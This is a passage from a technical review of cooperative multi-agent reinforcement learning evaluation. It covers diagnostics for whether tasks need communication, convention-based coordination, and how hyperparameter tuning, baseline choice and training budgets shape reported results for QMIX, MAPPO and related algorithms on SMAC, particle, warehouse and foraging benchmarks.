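Tessera and colleagues examined a wider range of tasks in 2026. Besides the particle environments, they used SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC-style battles with maps modelled on both SMAC and SMACv2, and MaBrax, in which each agent controls some of a robot's joints. The other tasks were Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and two versions of the cooking game Overcooked. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without a recurrent memory, on 37 scenarios with 10 seeds, and tuned the settings for each scenario. (In the first version of Overcooked, the agents see everything, so they trained only IPPO.)

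Their first diagnostic is the difference in return between runs with and without memory, paired by seed and algorithm. They count memory as useful if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to be positive, gives p < 0.05.

The other five diagnostics use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the average amount that knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, and I(X; Y | Z) is the average reduction when Z is already known. If X reveals the result Y of a fair coin toss, I(X; Y) is one bit, but I(X; Y | Z) is zero if Z has already revealed the result. Each diagnostic divides its mutual information by the uncertainty that was there to remove, which puts it between 0 and 1. Below, oᵢ is agent i's current observation, pᵢ its past before that observation, hᵢ the two together, and aᵢ its action.

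| Diagnostic | Quantity | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Observation relevance | I(oᵢ; aᵢ) | the agent reacts to what it sees now |
| History relevance | I(pᵢ; aᵢ \| oᵢ) | the agent also acts on what it saw before |
| Private information flow | I(hᵢ; aⱼ \| hⱼ) | agent i's information helps predict agent j's action |
| Action coupling | I(aᵢ; aⱼ \| oᵢ, oⱼ) | the agents' simultaneous actions go together |
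| Directed influence | average over time of I(pᵢ; aⱼ \| pⱼ) | agent i's past helps predict agent j's next action |

To see how large these values would be by chance, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated them. A scenario counted as having a property if any agent, under any of the training setups, scored above the average of the shuffled data. This rule is easy to pass, so a failure is more informative than a pass. To count as benefiting from memory, a scenario needed both a significant gain in return and a history relevance above chance.

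| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
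| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

Every scenario showed some dependence on history, but memory raised the return significantly in only 16. In the other 21, agents that reacted only to the current observation did about as well or better. Only the particle environments, three small worlds of moving discs, passed every test in every scenario. Overcooked's designers added hidden information to the second version, and the share of layouts with private information flow rose from 20% to 82%. For SMAX, the share was 67% with both kinds of map, so the SMACv2 redesign may not have increased the agents' dependence on each other's information.

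The 70% figure is weak evidence that these tasks need messages. Agent j chooses its action using only its own history hⱼ and independent randomness, so once hⱼ is known, agent i's history hᵢ gives no further information about the action. The true value of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) is therefore zero for every team whose agents act independently. In the coin game without messages, the value is zero because B's guess is independent of the coin, even though communication is worth 0.5. With messages it is still zero, because A's message is then part of B's history.

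The positive values must therefore come from estimating the quantity with limited data. Teammates' observations overlap, so if the estimate captures hⱼ imperfectly, hᵢ can supply some of the missing information. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased in finite samples and advise against using them as strict pass-or-fail tests. The measure did respond to the Overcooked redesign, so it may track something real, but it cannot be used to count the tasks in which a channel would help.

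Two of the particle environments show that these diagnostics can differ widely even when both tasks require communication. In Speaker-Listener, the listener learns its goal only through a channel with three symbols, and directed influence was above 0.15, the highest of the three tasks. In Simple Reference, each agent knows the other's goal and can send any of ten symbols at every step. Directed influence and private information flow stayed low, and history relevance was about 0.06, compared with about 0.10 in Speaker-Listener. Tessera and colleagues explain that agents can simply react to the goal information because it is available at every step. But in both tasks agents can learn their goals only from a partner, so they would fail without communication.

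Tessera and colleagues also stress that their diagnostics describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that a stronger or weaker algorithm could produce different results on the same task. In Hanabi, for example, memory did not help significantly, but they attribute this to the algorithms' failure to use it well. A low score can therefore mean either that a task is easy or that the algorithms failed to use the information available in it.

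### Winning by convention

Teams can also coordinate well without using any information. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a Prediction Game. Four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent can see what its two neighbours did in the previous step. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no input. The table shows the mean scores over 10 seeds, first for teams that trained together and then after the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed routine.

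| | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others, because a team can agree on a pattern. If everyone always plays the first action and predicts that everyone else will too, every prediction is correct. The sighted agents also relied on such patterns, and their actions depended little on what they saw. With unfamiliar partners, all four kinds of agent lost about half their score.

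The same networks could learn to use their observations when they had to. In another experiment, the agents trained from the start with two partners that cycled through the actions, beginning each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle. Agents without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the empty conventions came from the task design rather than the learning method.

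They found signs of the same problem in an established benchmark. On some MaBrax robots, blind agents earned a substantial return without observing even the time step. Such a task does require coordination, because a robot can't walk if its legs work against each other. But agents can learn that coordination during training, as in the doors game, and messages during the episode then add little.

### Tasks that silence should fail

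To test communication, researchers often build tasks in which one agent knows something that another must act on. The three-sensor task that Wang and colleagues used to test NDQ is simple enough to solve by hand. A target worth 20 is always present in area 1, and a target worth 30 appears in area 2 half the time. To find either target, two sensors must scan its area at the same time, and each scan reduces the reward by 5. Sensor 2 sits between the two areas and must help with whichever target the team pursues.

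When the second target appears, sensors 2 and 3 should scan area 2 while sensor 1 rests, for a reward of 30 − 10 = 20. When it does not, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1, for 20 − 10 = 10. A team that can communicate can therefore average 15 per step. Without communication, sensor 1 cannot observe which case it is in. If it always scans, the team earns 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. If it never scans, the average is 10. QMIX earned 12.5, so its agents learned the best policy available without communication, and communication is worth the remaining 2.5 per step.

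In Hallway, another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, two agents start at random distances of one to four steps from a goal. Each sees only its own position, and the team wins only if both reach the goal at the same time. NDQ's agents learned to walk to the last position before the goal, signal that they were there, and step forward together. They won every game even with 80% of their message bits removed, while QMIX lost about half.

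Silent agents could also win every game by following a convention of entering the goal on step 4. An agent that starts one step away would wait for three steps, and an agent that starts four steps away would leave immediately. QMIX's agents have recurrent memory and can count to four. Communication therefore cannot raise the best achievable win rate in Hallway, and could at most reduce the average arrival time from step 4 to step 3.1. QMIX loses games because it fails to learn such a convention. Messages may well make conventions easier to find, which is useful, but this differs from supplying information that silent agents cannot have. Hallway remains a standard test, and *MUTE* (2026) uses it with QMIX and MAPPO as silent baselines.

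Wang and colleagues also adapted SMAC. They cut the sight range from 9 to 2 and added maps with difficult terrain or random starting positions. The map that most clearly needs communication has an Overseer that has found four enemy Reapers at a random place, and two Roaches that start elsewhere and must go there to kill them. Only the Overseer knows where the enemy is, so the map is a large coin game. Other maps depend more on timing. On one, three Banelings must strike a Hydralisk together before a Medivac can heal it, and on another, five Zealots need the right positions and moments to attack an Ultralisk. Agents might be able to coordinate on these maps through a convention or a glimpse of a teammate, without communicating.

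Later papers have grouped some of these maps into one benchmark, often called SMAC-Comm. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as communication-intensive and includes the Zealot map. That description fits some maps better than others. *MUTE* calls communication essential in traffic junction, which is also truer of some versions than others. In CommNet's version of the four-way junction, cars with LSTMs avoided collisions in about 90% of episodes without communicating.

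Coordination can be required without being difficult. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn a series of Overcooked-style kitchens, has a setting that divides the kitchen so that neither cook can finish a soup alone. On the easiest level, this barely changed the score because the kitchens were so small that the agents easily learned to pass ingredients across the counter.

### The opposite risk

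A task built to need messages creates a different problem, since the designer decides in advance how much messages can add. In the coin game, suppose B's hint is right with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. The best silent team scores q and the best communicating team scores 1, so the value of communication is 1 − q, and the designer can set it anywhere from 0 to 0.5 by choosing q. Beating a silent baseline on such a task confirms that the designer hid useful information and that the method can learn to send it. How often messages would help on tasks not designed for them remains an open question.

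Such tasks can still distinguish between communicating methods. TarMAC, which has a communication channel, struggled on all six of Wang and colleagues' StarCraft maps. A baseline without communication is a less useful competitor on these tasks, but its score is needed to show how much the hidden information matters.

One remedy is to test both on tasks where communication is necessary and on tasks where it matters less. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* found that messages mattered less on some SMAC maps, and argues that a method should do well on both kinds of task. The paper added two harder tasks. In one, four agents must cut down 12 trees on an 8 × 8 grid, and each tree needs between one and four agents at the same time. The other is a traffic junction with ten cars. The paper's method beat the baselines by a substantial margin on both.

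A benchmark can also report the reward that needs coordination separately from the base reward, which does not. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) gives each part as a share of its own maximum, for both learned baselines and language models. This keeps readers from mistaking a method that raises only the base reward for one that coordinates better.

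## How much of a baseline's score comes from tuning and implementation?

Published win rates for QMIX on the SMAC map corridor, where six Zealots must block a narrow passage to beat 24 Zerglings, range from 0% to 100%. The algorithm is the same, but researchers chose different hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training), code and evaluation rules. A new method that beats QMIX on corridor may therefore have beaten a strong baseline or one that never learned the task.

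The table shows QMIX's win rate, in percent, on nine of SMAC's harder maps in two studies from 2021. Hu and colleagues ran QMIX in three ways: with its usual settings, with one tuned configuration for almost all maps, and with settings tuned for each map. Yu and colleagues tuned and ran their own version. The last row gives the mean of each column.

| Map | Hu: default | Yu: tuned | Hu: shared tuned settings | Hu: tuned per map |
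|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 9.4 | 84 | 93 |
| corridor | 0 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 82.8 | 75 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 39.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 75.8 | 90 | 90 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 57.9 | 73.5 | 94.3 | 97.3 |

Both studies trained for up to 10 million steps, but Hu and colleagues ran five seeds and Yu and colleagues six. Yu and colleagues scored each run by the median of its last ten evaluations, with 32 battles in each. Hu and colleagues report the "best median" win rate, which overstates the algorithm's performance if it means the highest point of the curve. If a team always has an 80% chance of winning, its measured win rate over 32 battles typically varies by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The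 median of five such runs varies by about 4 points, and the highest of 20 such medians averages about 87%.

Hu and colleagues also used a newer version of StarCraft II (4.10 instead of 4.6) and warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Their default also differs from the most common one, with batches of 128 episodes instead of 32. These differences make it risky to compare the Yu column with the others, but they do not affect comparisons among the three Hu columns, where the settings raise the average from 57.9% to 97.3%.

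### What changed QMIX's score

Hu and colleagues tested the settings one by one. The optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the network's weights, had the largest effect on corridor. QMIX's original code used RMSProp, which adjusts each weight's step based on the recent size of its gradients. Adam does this too, and also averages recent gradients so that consistent ones build up momentum. With several copies of the game running in parallel, switching to Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points.

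A second change replaced QMIX's usual learning target, which relies on its own value estimates, because these are poor early in training. The replacement, Peng's Q(λ), averages over targets that look one, two, three or more steps ahead, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. With λ = 0.6, the first three weights are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144, and QMIX learned faster. Raising λ to 0.9 harmed it because this puts more weight on long sums of rewards, which vary a lot.

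The other settings each involve a trade-off:

- Replay size. Learning was more stable with 5,000 stored episodes than with 20,000, partly because old episodes go out of date as teammates learn.
- Parallel rollouts. Running eight copies of the game instead of one collects data faster, but for the same total number of steps it leaves only an eighth as many rounds of learning. Fewer copies gave better final scores, at the cost of longer training and less stability.
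- Network width. Widening the layers from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Most of the benefit came from the agents' recurrent layers, not from the mixing network.
- Exploration schedule. QMIX's agents start by acting at random and gradually reduce the share of random actions to 5%. Taking 500,000 steps over this instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but with 1 million steps learning collapsed.

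After 100,000 steps, agents on the short exploration schedule act at random 5% of the time, while those on the 500,000-step schedule do so 81% of the time. If a team stops exploring before it has won a battle on the 6h_vs_8z map, it has little to learn from.

Searching over such settings takes a lot of computing time. The grid that Hu and colleagues list for value-based methods has 576 combinations (two optimisers, two learning rates, three batch sizes, three replay sizes, four values of λ and four exploration schedules). A run of 10 million steps took them up to nine hours on a desktop computer, so running each combination once on one map could take 216 days on that machine.

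### Is the tuned score a fair one?

The highest scores can be criticized as upper bounds because they come from tuning for each map. Someone with a new task does not know the best settings in advance, and choosing the best of many runs on the same map used for the final score also rewards lucky runs. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers ideally tune on one set of environments and compare algorithms on another. Hu and colleagues present their per-map results only to show the best QMIX can do.

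The objection applies to only a small part of the gain, because the shared settings account for 36.4 of the 39.4 points between the default and the per-map average. Hu and colleagues chose those settings by a grid search on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and made one exception, a longer exploration schedule for 6h_vs_8z. On the six other maps in the table, the default averaged 72% and the shared settings reached 100% on all six. A paper that reports 0% for QMIX on corridor therefore used a badly configured baseline, even if all maps must share one configuration.

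### Improvements that disappear with equal tuning

Many papers have proposed variants of QMIX that loosen its monotonicity constraint and reported that they beat it, but the results were inconsistent. QPLEX, which applies the constraint to the advantages of actions instead of their values, outperformed QMIX in its own paper's tests but did worse in another group's. The same was true of DOP, an actor-critic method that uses QMIX's way of combining values.

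Hu and colleagues tuned every algorithm with the same kind of grid search on the same two maps. They then compared the algorithms on the nine maps above and on a game in which predators must catch prey together, which they count as a tenth result, scored out of 40. QMIX averaged 94.9%. Among the other value-based methods, Qatten, which adds attention to the mixing network, averaged 92.7% (without the predator game), QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. LICA, an actor-critic method that drops the constraint completely, averaged 29.2%.

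This is good evidence that the variants' reported gains came largely from unequal settings, but weaker evidence that QMIX is the best of them. QMIX's lead depends mostly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two tuning maps, where it won 75% of games and the four other value-based methods won between 43% and 68%. On the other eight maps, QMIX averaged 96.8%, Qatten 96.5% and VDN 96.4%, which are too close to rank with five runs each.

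The equal treatment also disadvantaged some algorithms more than others. Hu and colleagues made the networks more similar in size, which cut LICA's critic from about 29.7 million weights to 389,000, and LICA's original results had used 64 million training steps. LICA's low average may therefore partly reflect its smaller network and shorter training. This explanation does not fit the value-based variants, which scored higher after the new tuning than in earlier papers and still did not beat QMIX.

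The value-based methods in this comparison differ by at most 4.4 points on average, whereas the shared settings added 36.4 points to QMIX. Anyone who tunes a new method but runs QMIX on default settings could easily mistake the gain from tuning for a better method. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many newer algorithms that had led on SMAC and football did worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks.

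### MAPPO and the case for PPO

When Yu and colleagues began their study, few multi-agent papers used PPO, and researchers generally believed that it needs many more training steps than off-policy methods such as QMIX. Yu and colleagues reimplemented QMIX and MADDPG, and state that they tuned every method with searches of equivalent size.

On SMAC, the best version of MAPPO matched or beat QMIX's median win rate on all 23 maps, and IPPO did so on 21. On the nine maps in the table above, MAPPO averaged 93.7%, IPPO 89.4% and QMIX 73.5%. In the three particle environments, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX. These results made PPO a standard baseline and undermined the assumption that independent learners must be weak.

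Yu and colleagues also explain why others may have got poor results from PPO. In single-agent tasks, researchers commonly split each batch of experience into 32 or 64 parts and reuse it tens of times. In SMAC, MAPPO solved none of the selected maps when the batch was split into just four parts, and not splitting it worked best on 22 of 23 maps. Reusing each batch 15 times gave poor results on MMM2 and corridor, while 5 or 10 times worked well. With parameter sharing, where all agents use one network, MAPPO won 90.6% of its battles on MMM2, compared with 13.0% when each agent had its own. A MAPPO baseline that uses common single-agent settings or separate networks can therefore be as misleading as a badly tuned QMIX.

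The claim that MAPPO and QMIX were tuned equally is open to doubt. The values that Yu and colleagues list for SMAC make 1,728 combinations for MAPPO and roughly 144 for QMIX, so if the searches were the same size, they could not have covered every combination for both. More seriously, the QMIX search left out settings that Hu and colleagues found important. QMIX explored for 50,000 steps on every map, learned from batches of 32 episodes and had networks 64 units wide. On 6h_vs_8z, where a longer exploration schedule helped a lot, this QMIX had a win rate of 9.4%, compared with 88.3% for MAPPO. With the shared settings of Hu and colleagues, QMIX reached 84%.

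Across the nine maps, that version of QMIX averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for MAPPO in the study by Yu and colleagues. These averages can't show which is better, because the game versions and scoring rules differed, but with scores this close there is no good evidence for the 20-point lead. There is solid evidence that MAPPO and IPPO are strong baselines, but not that they are stronger than QMIX.

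The ranking also depends on the information each method receives in training. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, MAPPO's critic received the global state and features specific to each agent, while QMIX's mixing network received only the global state. When they gave the mixing network all the agents' observations as well, QMIX's win rate on 6h_vs_8z rose from 9.4% to 39.8%, although on corridor it fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.2%.

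Yu and colleagues also compared the methods after fewer training steps, to match an earlier paper. On the MMM2 map, QMIX then had a win rate of 82.8%, MAPPO 51.6% and IPPO 26.6%. With the full training of up to 10 million steps, MAPPO reached 90.6% and QMIX 87.5%. On the corridor map, MAPPO was ahead at both training lengths. PPO's reputation for needing more data was therefore accurate for some maps, and the choice of training length can favour either method.

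The gap was much larger in the football scenarios, where MAPPO scored in 66–95% of attempts and QMIX in 3–16%. Yu and colleagues list a search over settings for MAPPO in football but none for QMIX, so these QMIX scores are probably a poor estimate of what it could achieve.

### A different ranking on SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm on SMACv2 for 10 million steps with three seeds and found that QMIX generally outperformed MAPPO. QMIX was clearly better on two of the Protoss scenarios, with 20 agents against 20 enemies and with 10 against 11. On most others the final win rates were similar, but QMIX reached them in fewer steps. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that giving MAPPO's critic the global state helped little. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, especially those with 20 agents on each side.

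There are at least two possible reasons for the change in ranking. The tasks are different, and Ellis and colleagues ran QMIX with the tuned code from Hu and colleagues, not the version that Yu and colleagues compared with MAPPO. MAPPO was still improving at the end of training in several scenarios, and Ellis and colleagues note that it might overtake QMIX with a larger training budget. QMIX uses more memory than MAPPO because of its replay buffer.

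A lead on one benchmark therefore doesn't justify using only MAPPO or only QMIX as the silent baseline on another. Running both takes more compute, but it protects the comparison if one of them fails for reasons unrelated to communication.

### The same map in different papers

The simulator's version matters because researchers often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper. For example, in the comparison after fewer steps, Yu and colleagues took the results for RODE, a competing method, from its original paper. If those earlier experiments used an older version of StarCraft II, the two methods may have played slightly different games.

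Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, investigated how much of the variation such differences explain. They collected results from 75 papers and examined QMIX, the most common algorithm. Its reported win rates on the MMM2 map differed widely between papers. The game's version and the length of training explained part of this, but papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they mentioned, still reported different scores.

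Gorsane and colleagues repeated the check on three more maps, bane_vs_bane, 3m and 27m_vs_30m, using only results after 2 million steps. The differences between papers were larger than those between versions of the game. They attribute the differences that the game version doesn't explain to unreported implementation details or to differences in how the papers measured performance.

Random variation between runs probably explains only a little of the differences in a baseline's reported scores. In Yu and colleagues' study, QMIX's win rate on MMM2 had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points across seeds. Gorsane and colleagues also read some scores off published graphs, but kept their readings within 5% of the plotted values.

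A baseline score copied from another paper therefore cannot serve as a control for a new communication method. Researchers need to run the baseline themselves, on the same version of the game and for the same number of steps as the new method, and should check that its score is at least close to the best reported by others.

### Settings in use now

The tuned settings from 2021 have become a common starting point. Hu and colleagues released their code as PyMARL2, and *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses PyMARL2's version of QMIX as a baseline, with the Adam optimiser, λ = 0.6 and eight parallel copies of the game. The table compares this configuration with the two in *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), which are QMIX's older defaults and the settings that worked in the Robotic Warehouse.

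| Setting | Older default | PyMARL2, as used in *MA-JEPA* | Tuned for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Replay size | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Steps until exploration reaches its minimum | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The warehouse settings contradict the advice from SMAC. Hu and colleagues recommend a small replay buffer and saw learning collapse when exploration lasted 1 million steps. In the warehouse, rewards are rare, so agents that stop exploring early may never find one. *MARL Warehouse Robots* calls longer exploration critical and also lengthens training from 2 million to 20 million steps, so the share of training spent reducing exploration rises from 2.5% to 25%. A QMIX configuration that works well on SMAC can therefore perform poorly on a task with rare rewards.

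*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) documents a more thorough search on a new combat benchmark. Two studies tested 28 configurations, each on the same three seeds, for a total of 84 runs of about 40 million steps. For QMIX, the largest gain came from multiplying all rewards by 10. This doesn't change which policy is best, so the gain came from making the network easier to train. Updating the target network more often and doubling the amount of training per game step also helped. The final QMIX runs reduced exploration over 2 million steps.

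Papers still tune methods unevenly, sometimes in the baseline's favour. *Coordination Matters* (2026) searches over the learning rate and exploration schedule for IQL, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN at three problem sizes, but runs MAPPO and IPPO with a public code library's settings, without a search for each environment. If QMIX beats MAPPO in such a comparison, part of the difference may come from the search. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) searches settings for its QMIX-based baselines separately on each SMAC map, which gives them strong scores but carries the risk of tuning and testing on the same map.

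The amount of tuning needed depends on whether the aim is a good score or a reliable ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of general policy learning rather than teams, tried up to 200 configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25–50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On discrete-control tasks, the ranking settled faster, mostly within 10–25 trials. A search can therefore find strong settings for every method and still rank them incorrectly. Running more seeds does not solve this, because it shows how much one configuration's score varies, not whether a better configuration exists.

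For a new method that builds on QMIX, an easier safeguard is to keep everything else the same. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs its SMACv2 baselines with PyMARL2's tuned settings and its own methods with the same settings and code, replacing only the mixing network. Since nobody tuned those settings for the new mixing network, any tuning advantage goes to the baselines.

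## Can the choice of baselines, tasks or runs decide the result?

Even when researchers tune every algorithm fairly and run them all on the same code, they choose which baselines to include, which tasks to report and how many training runs to do, and each of these choices can make a losing method come out ahead.

Most of the evidence on rival algorithms comes from one large benchmark. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) trained nine algorithms, none with a message channel, on 25 tasks. The algorithms are IQL, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG, COMA, IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and MAA2C. The last two are simpler relatives of IPPO and MAPPO that use each batch of experience for a single update. The tasks are six repeated matrix games, four particle tasks, five SMAC maps, seven Level-Based Foraging tasks and three Robotic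 Warehouse tasks.

In each environment, the researchers tuned every algorithm on one task, with three seeds per combination of settings, and used the best settings on the environment's other tasks. The final runs used five seeds and took about 139,000 processor hours, not counting the tuning. The table shows each algorithm's mean return on five of the tasks, at the point in training where that mean was highest. Higher is better, and the maximum in foraging is 1.

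| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | MADDPG | COMA | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener (particle) | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −13.6 | −30.4 | −13.1 | −10.7 |
| Tag (particle) | 22.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| MMM2 (SMAC) | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
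| Warehouse, "tiny", 4 robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 31.8 | 49.4 |

### Rivals that are bound to lose

On the tiny warehouse task with four robots, MAPPO scored 49.4 and QMIX scored 0.3. A new method that scored 20 would beat QMIX by a factor of 67 and still earn less than half of MAPPO's return. QMIX did better than MAPPO in Tag, where three predators chase a faster prey. A method that scored 25 there would beat MAPPO by 35% but fall 20% short of QMIX. Across the 19 tasks that were not matrix games, MAPPO had the higher mean on 14 and QMIX on the other five.

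A researcher can end up with only weak baselines without meaning to. PyMARL, the code library released with SMAC, contained IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX. Someone who ran all four on the tiny warehouse would report no score above 1.2. The comparison would include a baseline that had learned the task only after Papoudakis and colleagues added the other five algorithms in an extended version, EPyMARL.

A strict-sounding rule from Gorsane and colleagues can fail in the same way. They recommend comparing a new method at least with the best published method of its kind. For example, a value-based, off-policy method should be compared with the best value-based, off-policy method. In the tiny warehouse, the best such method in the benchmark is VDN, which scores 0.8.

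MADDPG is an easy baseline to beat, so choosing it can make a new method look strong. It scored below MAPPO on all 19 tasks outside the matrix games, and Papoudakis and colleagues found it worse than every algorithm except COMA on most tasks. They attribute this to the biased gradient of the Gumbel-Softmax, which MADDPG uses because all these tasks have discrete actions. Beating MADDPG by a large margin on a grid world is therefore almost no evidence that a method is good. MADDPG is still a common baseline, and Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, found it in 25.8% of the papers they reviewed from 2022, down from 35.2% in earlier years.

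Speaker-Listener matters most for communication research, because the listener can learn its goal only from the speaker's signal. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a poor solution that earns about −17, probably by having the listener ignore the speaker and wait somewhere between the landmarks. IQL's average was no better. A new method that beats IQL on this task may only have learned to use a signal the environment already provides, which seven of the nine algorithms managed to some degree.

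There are also tasks on which every baseline fails. In the penalty game, two agents choose among three actions for 25 rounds. They receive 10 if one plays the first action and the other the third, 2 if both play the second, and a penalty k if both play the first or both play the third. Other combinations earn nothing. A fixed convention earns 25 × 10 = 250. With k = 0, all nine algorithms found it. With k at −25 or lower and a network shared between the agents, all nine ended at about 50, the return from playing the safe second action in every round. A new method that found the convention would then score about five times as much as any baseline. But neither agent has private information, so the value of communication is zero, and the margin would measure only how well the method escapes relative overgeneralisation.

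The choice of score can also shrink or reverse a lead. Papoudakis and colleagues report each algorithm's highest return and its average return over all evaluations during training, which is higher when an algorithm learns quickly. On Tag, QMIX leads MAPPO by 12.7 points on highest return but by 1.2 on average return, where VDN (15.2) is marginally ahead of QMIX (15.0). On the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, IQL had the highest return, but IPPO won more battles (72% against 67%).

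### Parameter sharing

When agents share parameters, one network learns from every agent's experience, so a team of ten gives it ten times as many trajectories as a network that serves a single agent would get. Papoudakis and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with and without parameter sharing. The table gives win rates in percent on two SMAC maps.

| Map and network | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
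| MMM2, shared | 73 | 89 | 89 |
| MMM2, separate | 0 | 58 | 23 |
| corridor, shared | 68 | 44 | 53 |
| corridor, separate | 1 | 8 | 40 |

On corridor, MAPPO is ahead of QMIX when agents share networks and far behind when they have separate ones. MAPPO's lead with sharing is not reliable, because results varied widely across the five seeds (the 95% intervals are roughly ±30 points). Its collapse without sharing is reliable, and Yu and colleagues saw a similar collapse on MMM2.

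Parameter sharing does not always help. COMA scored higher with separate networks on all four particle tasks, rising from 8.7 to 19.1 on Tag. A shared network can also become a bottleneck when agents have different roles. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2025) reports that parameter sharing can make teams less robust.

CommNet and most methods based on it use one network shared by all agents, whereas the original MADDPG gives each agent its own actor and critic. On Tag, MADDPG averaged 12.5 with shared networks and 2.8 with separate ones. So if a communication method with a shared network beats MADDPG with separate networks, part of the margin may come from the sharing rather than the communication.

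### Ten times the samples

Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many environment steps as off-policy ones. The budgets were 20 million and 2 million steps in the particle and foraging tasks, and 40 million and 4 million in SMAC and the warehouse. On the tiny warehouse, where MAPPO scored 49.4 and QMIX scored 0.3, MAPPO therefore had 40 million steps and QMIX had 4 million.

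The argument for giving on-policy algorithms more steps is that QMIX, like other off-policy algorithms, reuses stored steps, so an equal number would favour it. With a fast simulator, the extra steps take little time, and Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is not generally slower in real time. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the same ratio of on-policy to off-policy steps in their protocol.

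How far the argument holds depends on how fast the simulator runs. Papoudakis and colleagues timed their environments on one processor core, with agents acting at random. A step of the four-agent foraging task in the table above took 0.25 milliseconds, so 20 million steps take about 1.4 hours. A step of MMM2 took 2.25 milliseconds, so 4 million steps take 2.5 hours and 40 million take about 25. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* that interacting with the environment often takes more resources than any other part of training. With physical robots it nearly always does, and there a method that needs ten times the data is worse.

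The smaller budget can also severely limit the off-policy methods. The exploration schedule that made QMIX work in *MARL Warehouse Robots* lasts 5 million steps, but QMIX had only 4 million steps of training in this benchmark, and the hyperparameter search tried schedules of 50,000 and 200,000 steps. The tiny warehouse with four robots was also the tuning task, and if every combination of settings scores near zero, choosing the best one is not much better than choosing at random. QMIX's 0.3 is a fair result for that budget, but it is a poor estimate of how well QMIX can perform in a warehouse.

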